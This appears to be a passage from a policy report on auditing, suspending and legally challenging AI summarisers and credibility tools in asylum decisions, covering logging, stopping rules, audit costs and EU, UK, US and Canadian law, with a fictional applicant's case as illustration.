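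For each case, a log should record the model version, the prompt, the input, the output, the time and which official opened it. Norris told Parliament in a written answer that the questions officials put to the British policy-search tool "have and will be logged, and are auditable". To find out whether a bad answer affected a claim, an auditor would also need the answer and a link to the case. The logs need the same protection as the asylum file because they will contain testimony that could endanger applicants or their families if it leaked.

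### Who audits, and what the public sees

The auditor should have no stake in the result, which rules out the developer and the unit that hopes to save time. An outside body needs access to real transcripts, the power to choose its own sample and a guarantee that the authority cannot block publication. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* recommends asking the people who deploy a tool how they decided it was ready, how they monitor it and how they know when to withdraw it. The auditor should report a vague answer to the last question as a finding.

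The authority can publish almost everything except the testimony: the permitted uses, the codebook, the prompts, the limits it set, how the auditor picked the sample and the full error tables. It should also publish failed tests and earlier versions, because otherwise it could try ten prompts and report only the one that passed. Open Rights Group has asked the Home Office for an independent audit of both British tools in live use, with published findings.

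### When to stop

After a tool goes into use, the auditor keeps checking a random sample. The Home Office's inbox received only seven messages in four months, which suggests that reports from officials can't replace these checks.

A stopping rule states in advance which result will suspend the tool. Suppose experts check 50 random summaries a week, and an update raises the tool's rate of severe errors from its usual 1% to 5%. If a single severe error were enough to suspend the tool, it would be suspended in about 39% of weeks even at the usual rate. With a threshold of three severe errors in a week's sample, a false alarm would occur about once in 72 weeks. The chance of detecting the higher rate would be 46% each week, so detection would take just over two weeks on average. At 96,000 claims a year, with one summary each, the tool would produce about 200 summaries with severe errors in that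 time.

Checking more summaries would shorten the delay. A single error of a kind that will recur, such as a wrong calendar conversion, can also be enough, because the authority then knows that other files contain it.

Amsterdam built an algorithm called Smart Check to detect welfare fraud and tested it for bias. The tests showed bias, so the city revised the algorithm and tried it on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Authorities are often reluctant to do this once they have paid for a system. Amsterdam had followed recommended practice and spent a great deal of time and money without producing a fair tool, but the pilot kept Smart Check out of routine use.

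There is little evidence on how well organisations test and audit AI tools over the long term. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI, found many papers that called for clear ownership, feedback channels and plans for retiring models, but few direct observations of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire them.

### Finding and reopening affected cases

Suspending a tool does not help people whose claims it has already affected. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for remedies for them. The authority has to identify these people before it can provide any.

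Suppose an auditor discovers that the summariser has been dropping corrections that applicants made late in their interviews. The authority would pause the removal of everyone who might be affected and use the logs to list the claims processed with the faulty version. A program could search those transcripts for phrases such as "I made a mistake earlier", but it would miss some corrections, so experts would also check a random sample of the files it had not flagged. For each refused applicant, an official who had not worked on the claim would then read the transcript without the summary and decide whether the refusal should stand. The authority would also try to contact people it had already removed.

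Rechecking the claims affected by a fault in the tool is manageable if the logs are good. If a search of the logs found 1,000 affected claims and officials had refused 52% of them, rereading those 520 transcripts at 72 minutes each would take about 620 hours. Without logs, the authority would have to recheck every refusal from the affected period, about 50,000 a year at the same refusal rate, or leave the mistakes in place.

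Deciding whether to reopen claims that officials granted is harder. The same fault may have hidden a real contradiction, but reopening a grant would put a person's protection in doubt because of the authority's own mistake. If wrong refusals do more harm than wrong grants, the authority should review refusals first and reopen a grant only on specific evidence that it was wrong.

### What an audit costs

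Checking a tool uses up some of the time it saves. In the Home Office's pilot, officials with summaries were 23 minutes faster per case, which would save 36,800 hours a year over 96,000 claims. If two experts each spent 90 minutes on every one of 3,000 test summaries, the test would take 9,000 hours, about a quarter of the first year's saving. One expert checking 50 live summaries a week at the same pace would add 3,900 hours a year. The tool would still save time overall, unless the supplier changed the model every three months and each change required a full new test.

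A bad tool takes much less work to test. The UK's live checks found failure rates of at least 15%. At those rates, an auditor could expect 15 or more failures in a sample of 100 summaries and could stop there. Only a tool that does well on a few hundred cases needs the larger test. The authority could also accept a limit of 1% for severe errors instead of 0.1%. This would cut the test to 300 cases and 900 hours, but the authority would then have to defend allowing up to 960 severe errors a year.

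The objection is strongest for small countries, because the size of the test depends on the error rate the authority wants to rule out and hardly at all on the number of claims. A country that decides 5,000 claims a year would save about 1,900 hours a year with the tool, so the 9,000-hour test would take almost as much time as the tool saves in five years. Several countries could share the work of testing one tool, but each would still have to check it on its own interviews and languages. If even that is too much work, the country is better off without the tool, since the time it appears to save would come from skipping the checks.

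## Legal duties, notice and appeal

The law requires only some of the checks that a good audit would include, and which ones depends largely on whether a tool counts as part of the decision. Under EU law, a program that scores an applicant's credibility clearly counts, but one that summarises the interview usually doesn't, although a faulty summary can also lead to a refusal.

### Which tools are high-risk in the EU

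The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that help authorities examine asylum applications, expressly including those that assess how reliable the evidence is. The Act lists lie detectors and similar tools separately.

A system on the list can still be exempt if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only does narrow procedural or preparatory work. The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a help page from the European Commission, gives examples:

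| What the system does | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Assesses whether a story is plausible and gives the official a credibility signal | High-risk |
| Picks out differences from earlier statements that matter for credibility | High-risk |
| Suggests a country of origin from recorded speech | High-risk |
| Highlights word-for-word differences between statements without judging them | Exempt |
| Produces a neutral summary of an interview | Exempt |
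| Looks for patterns in finished decisions, for quality reports | Exempt |

On this reading, Germany's dialect recognition is high-risk. The Danish labelling program would be exempt if an authority ran it on finished decisions to check their quality, but high-risk if officials ran it on interview transcripts in live cases.

Leaving the final decision to an official does not take a system out of the high-risk class. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, whether or not a human is involved. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* reports that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. EU data law defines profiling as the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as reliability, and a credibility score fits that definition well.

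The examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are guidance based on the Commission's own interpretation of the Act. They are not legally binding, and a court could interpret the Act differently.

### Whether a summary is really exempt

The exemption is for neutral summaries, so a system loses it by adding anything that is not in the applicant's statements. The summary in the earlier example did this when it moved the arrest of Daniel, the fictional schoolteacher, from March to February.

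No developer intends such mistakes, so a developer could argue that the system's purpose is still a neutral summary. A regulator could reply that a tool with the British pilot's 9% error rate does not produce neutral summaries in practice. The Commission's examples don't settle which reading is correct.

Even an accurate summary is hard to make neutral. In its notes on lie detectors, the AI Act Service Desk describes a harmless summary as "non-prioritised". But reducing 50 pages to a short document requires deciding which parts matter, and in an asylum case that choice can affect whether the official believes the applicant.

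The exemptions can also favour the riskier tool. Suppose a program checks a draft refusal by finding the passages in which Daniel supposedly contradicted himself. The program is high-risk if it picks out differences that matter for credibility. It would be exempt if it only highlighted differences in wording, but that would be of little use because a questionnaire and a transcript differ in almost every sentence. A useful checking program would therefore be subject to heavier duties than the summariser, even though it could reveal the summariser's mistake.

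### The AI Act's duties and their new date

The developer of a high-risk system must test its accuracy, build in automatic logging and design it so that people can oversee it. An authority that uses the system must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and tell applicants that it is using the system. If a decision based on the system's output harms an applicant's rights, the applicant can ask the authority to explain what part the system played.

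These duties would provide much of what an audit needs, but they have weaknesses. Developers of asylum tools check their own compliance, with no outside body involved. Authorities must keep the logs for at least six months. If appeals took 72 weeks, as in Britain, an authority that kept them only for the minimum period would delete them long before a judge heard the case.

Outsiders would also struggle to find out which tools exist. Most high-risk systems go into a public EU database, but asylum systems go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain supervisory authorities can access. This secrecy is easier to justify for border surveillance, where people could use the details to avoid detection, than for a program that summarises interviews.

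The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for asylum tools, mainly because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Public authorities whose systems are already in use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. An authority that introduced a credibility tool on 1 December 2027 could therefore use it for 32 months before the duties applied. Suppliers often replace language models, so authorities and regulators may well disagree about whether a new model counts as a significant change.

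The right to an explanation is not one of the postponed provisions, but it will probably have no effect before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not start until that date.

Under the same regulation, equality bodies and similar watchdogs now request documents about a system from the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. The authority must obtain the documents from the developer or user where necessary. The watchdogs keep any powers they have under other laws. This route matters more than usual for asylum tools because applicants and their lawyers cannot consult the register themselves.

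### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

EU data-protection law already applies to asylum authorities. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A state can authorise such decisions by law if it protects the people concerned. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use data about religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, which many asylum files contain.

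Article 22 may be relevant to asylum cases even though an official signs every decision, because the Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted it broadly. In December 2023, the Court ruled on a case in which a bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only provided information and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

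The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. The bank could not explain how the score was produced. The agency could, but on SCHUFA's view it would have had no duty to do so.

How far this reasoning applies in asylum cases depends on the tool:

- **A credibility score in a live case** would probably qualify if officials nearly always followed it. The score and the refusal might come from the same authority, but the applicant would face the same problem as the borrower.
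- **A credibility label on a finished decision** does not qualify while researchers use it only for statistics, because it has no effect on the applicant. That would change if an authority used old labels to choose whose protection to review.
- **A summary** is the least likely to qualify. The SCHUFA score was a prediction that nearly settled the matter, while a summary contains no verdict and the official still has to reach one.

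There is a reasonable argument that the SCHUFA ruling should also apply to summaries. An official who reads only the summary depends entirely on the model for the facts, and cannot explain why it left out the words about Daniel's cousin. But the ruling concerned a score, so a court would have to extend it to cover summaries.

Heavy reliance on a credibility score is also hard to prove. If officials refused 95% of applicants with low scores, they might be following the score or reaching the same view from the transcript. An authority could test this by giving officials the same closed files with and without the score, but an applicant could not.

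Other data rights apply regardless of how much a human was involved. Applicants can ask for their personal data and have mistakes corrected. In *YS and Others* (2014), decided under the law before the GDPR, the Court considered internal notes that Dutch officials had written about residence applications. It held that the facts about the applicant were personal data but the legal analysis was not. A summary of an interview consists almost entirely of such facts, so an applicant has a good claim to see what it contains.

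### The British legal opinion

The UK has no AI act. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion dated 22 February 2026, examines the Home Office's two asylum tools under existing law. Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, commissioned it from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, and it is legal argument, not a ruling.

The barristers argue that fairness gives applicants a common law right to know that officials are using AI on their claim and how, and to receive the summary. They consider the failure to tell applicants "likely to be unlawful". Their main reason is that the stakes are high and applicants are well placed to correct a summary of their own words.

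The Home Office had already said, in reply to a freedom-of-information request, that it would not inform applicants because the summary is an additional aid and does not replace the full transcript. The department could also argue that caseworkers have always made private notes, which nobody sends to applicants for correction.

The comparison with notes is the Home Office's best argument, but a caseworker who writes notes has conducted the interview or read the transcript, while one who opens an AI summary may have done neither. The barristers accept that there is no problem with the evidence considered if the caseworker reads the whole transcript. The dispute is therefore largely about what officials do in practice, which the Home Office has not measured.

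The opinion also relies on a duty to make reasonable inquiries before acting, known as the Tameside duty after a 1976 case. The barristers argue that this duty is more demanding in asylum cases because of what is at stake. They say the Home Office had to find out how often both tools are wrong, whether they harm the quality of decisions, whether they disadvantage some groups, and whether something simpler would work. A simpler program could, for example, list the paragraphs in which an applicant mentions torture, without writing any new text. The department also has to keep monitoring the tools after launch.

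Two further arguments concern individual refusals. Officials must consider all the relevant evidence, so a refusal may be unlawful if the official relied on a summary that left out something important. A refusal based on a false statement in the summary may also be unlawful for a material error of fact. In February, the barristers could find no clear guidance requiring officials to read all the original material. Norris told Parliament in April that officials must do so, which weakens that criticism, but the barristers also want an audit trail.

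The European Convention on Human Rights forbids the UK from sending anyone to face torture or inhuman treatment, and requires it to examine the risk rigorously. The barristers think these duties would rule out letting AI decide claims, and probably also a practice of using unreliable summaries without safeguards such as a robust appeal. They do not think the duties rule out all use of AI.

British public bodies must also consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes and religions. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had not done enough to check facial-recognition software for bias. The Home Office could face a similar challenge because it acknowledged that its summariser pilot was too small to test all characteristics. The barristers could not tell whether the department had met the duty, because it had not published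 its equality assessment when they wrote.

### British data law

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. SCHUFA does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. An official who studies the transcript clearly provides that involvement. It is less clear whether an official who reads only the summary does, but that official still weighs the facts and reaches the conclusion, so these rules probably don't cover the summariser.

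The barristers rely instead on the ordinary rights to information, access, accuracy and correction. They argue that every inaccurate summary of personal data is a breach. That may go too far, because whether there is a breach also depends on whether the organisation took reasonable steps to correct its mistakes. But a department that never shows people their summaries gives up the easiest way to find errors.

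An exemption allows the Home Office to withhold most of these rights where using them would be likely to harm immigration control. The barristers cannot see how it would apply here, and showing Daniel a summary of his own interview seems unlikely to help anyone evade immigration control. The prompt is different, and the Home Office refused to release it because of concerns about cyber security and abuse. A person who knew exactly what the model looks for could try to shape an interview to suit it, although the barristers find this concern hard to understand.

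### Referral without an interview in the United States

In the United States, people who applied for asylum before the government tried to deport them used to get an interview with an asylum officer. An interim rule that took effect on 28 July 2026 allows officers to send many of these applications straight to an immigration judge on the basis of the file, without an interview (USCIS, 2026). USCIS, the agency that employs the officers, still interviews applicants before it grants or denies asylum itself.

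The agency estimates that the rule could affect about 132,000 new applicants a year and up to 444,724 of the 1.43 million people already waiting. These figures cover people who applied too late, face another legal bar or would be refused as a matter of discretion. They leave out people whose claims officers consider weak on the merits, because the agency has no estimate for that group.

USCIS argues that the interviews duplicated work, since a judge would hear these cases anyway, and that strong claims will now move faster. It admits that officers may refer some people they could have granted asylum, but expects this to be rare. That prediction is hard to check, because an officer who doesn't interview an applicant can't know what the interview would have revealed.

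The rule also ends the requirement that the referral letter assess the applicant's credibility. The agency says officers waste time on this assessment when they refer someone on another ground, such as a missed deadline. The letter must still give the basis for the referral, so an applicant referred for lack of credibility should learn that. But an officer who doubts an applicant's story and also finds a missed deadline can now mention only the deadline, and the applicant may go to court unaware of the doubt.

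The American tool that flags similar wording in written applications might flag Daniel's statement because he used the same translator as ten other people. He could explain this in a minute at an interview. Under the new rule, however, an officer can refer his case based on the file alone, and the letter need not mention the flag if it gives a different ground for the referral.

Daniel can tell his story to the judge, but a government lawyer may argue against him at the hearing. The statute allows judges to disbelieve an applicant because of an inconsistency unrelated to the core of the claim. Daniel has a right to examine the evidence the government presents against him, but a flag that only influenced the officer may never be presented as evidence.

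General federal rules on AI offer limited help. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. It defined high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency could argue that a flag falls outside this definition because it only prompts an officer to look more closely. The immigration courts' August 2025 memorandum on generative AI did not ban its use or require everyone to disclose it, but left judges free to set their own disclosure rules.

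### Canada's directive on automated decisions

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and covers technology that assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers. It would probably cover a tool that summarises asylum interviews, even if an official reads the transcript and makes the decision. This makes the Canadian approach broader than Article 22 of the GDPR.

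Before using such a system, a department must complete a questionnaire about the likely harm and publish the result. The answers place the system on one of four levels, ranging from brief, easily reversed effects to irreversible ones. Returning a refugee to persecution would belong at the highest level. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision. The directive also requires notice, an explanation of decisions, tests for bias and information about how to challenge the result.

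Daniel would therefore have a better chance in Canada of learning that a tool had been used in his case. But the department answers the questionnaire about its own system and could describe a summariser as office software that does not assist anyone's judgment. The directive is also an internal government rule, so breaching it does not automatically invalidate a refusal. A published assessment would show that the tool existed, but not that it had left out Daniel's cousin.

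### From notice to appeal in Daniel's case

Suppose a British caseworker refuses Daniel's asylum claim because of the faulty summary. The refusal letter states that he changed the date of his arrest and told his interviewer that he had given the police no names.

Nobody has told Daniel about the AI, so he has no particular reason to suspect it. He can get the transcript and audio recording of his interview, but he has to make a data request to see the summary. The Home Office normally has a month to respond, and he has only 14 days to appeal, so he must appeal without the summary and add it to his case later, if he thinks to ask for it.

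Once the applicant has the summary, he can demand a correction. But correcting a record does not reverse a decision an official has already based on it, so he still needs the appeal.

The contents of the refusal letter determine how easily his lawyer can find the mistake. The claim that he gave no names is easy to check, because the transcript includes the words "apart from my cousin's". An omission is harder to notice, because if the summary had left out the officer's threat to kill Daniel, the letter would probably not mention it either. If the summary only made his account seem vague, the letter would contain an opinion about his testimony and no false fact to disprove.

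On appeal, the judge can hear Daniel, read the transcript and reject the supposed contradictions without knowing that AI was involved. This makes a full appeal a valuable safeguard for Daniel, but it does little to expose the AI's fault, because the mistake looks like a caseworker's slip.

Suppose the same fault led to 100 wrong refusals, 70 of the applicants appealed, and 50 won. Different judges would correct 50 mistakes that seemed unrelated. The other 50 refusals would stand, and nobody would have a reason to look for a common cause.

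Other systems give Daniel different chances to find an error:

| System | What could reveal the error | Where it can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The transcript, the recording and the refusal letter | No notice, and no summary unless he requests his data |
| EU state with an exempt summariser | The interview record, written reasons and a data request | The AI Act's duties of notice and explanation do not apply, and the register is closed |
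| United States | A new hearing before a judge | He may get no interview at which to explain a flag, and the referral letter may leave out doubts about credibility |
| Canada | Notice, an explanation and a published assessment | The department may decide that the directive does not cover the tool |

The European Union's common asylum procedure, which has applied since June 2026, gives applicants a chance to correct factual errors and mistranslations in the interview record before the authority decides. In most member states, Daniel could therefore correct the transcript, but that would not help if the official then relied on a summary that Daniel had never seen.

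The simplest remedy is to send applicants the summary with the transcript before the decision, as the British barristers propose. Daniel would probably spot both mistakes immediately. Many other applicants would need a translation, and those without a lawyer might not realise that a missing sentence could matter. If an applicant didn't object to the summary, officials might also hold that against them later. The authority would need a rule that failing to object does not count as agreeing with the summary, and that the transcript or recording prevails whenever the summary differs from it.
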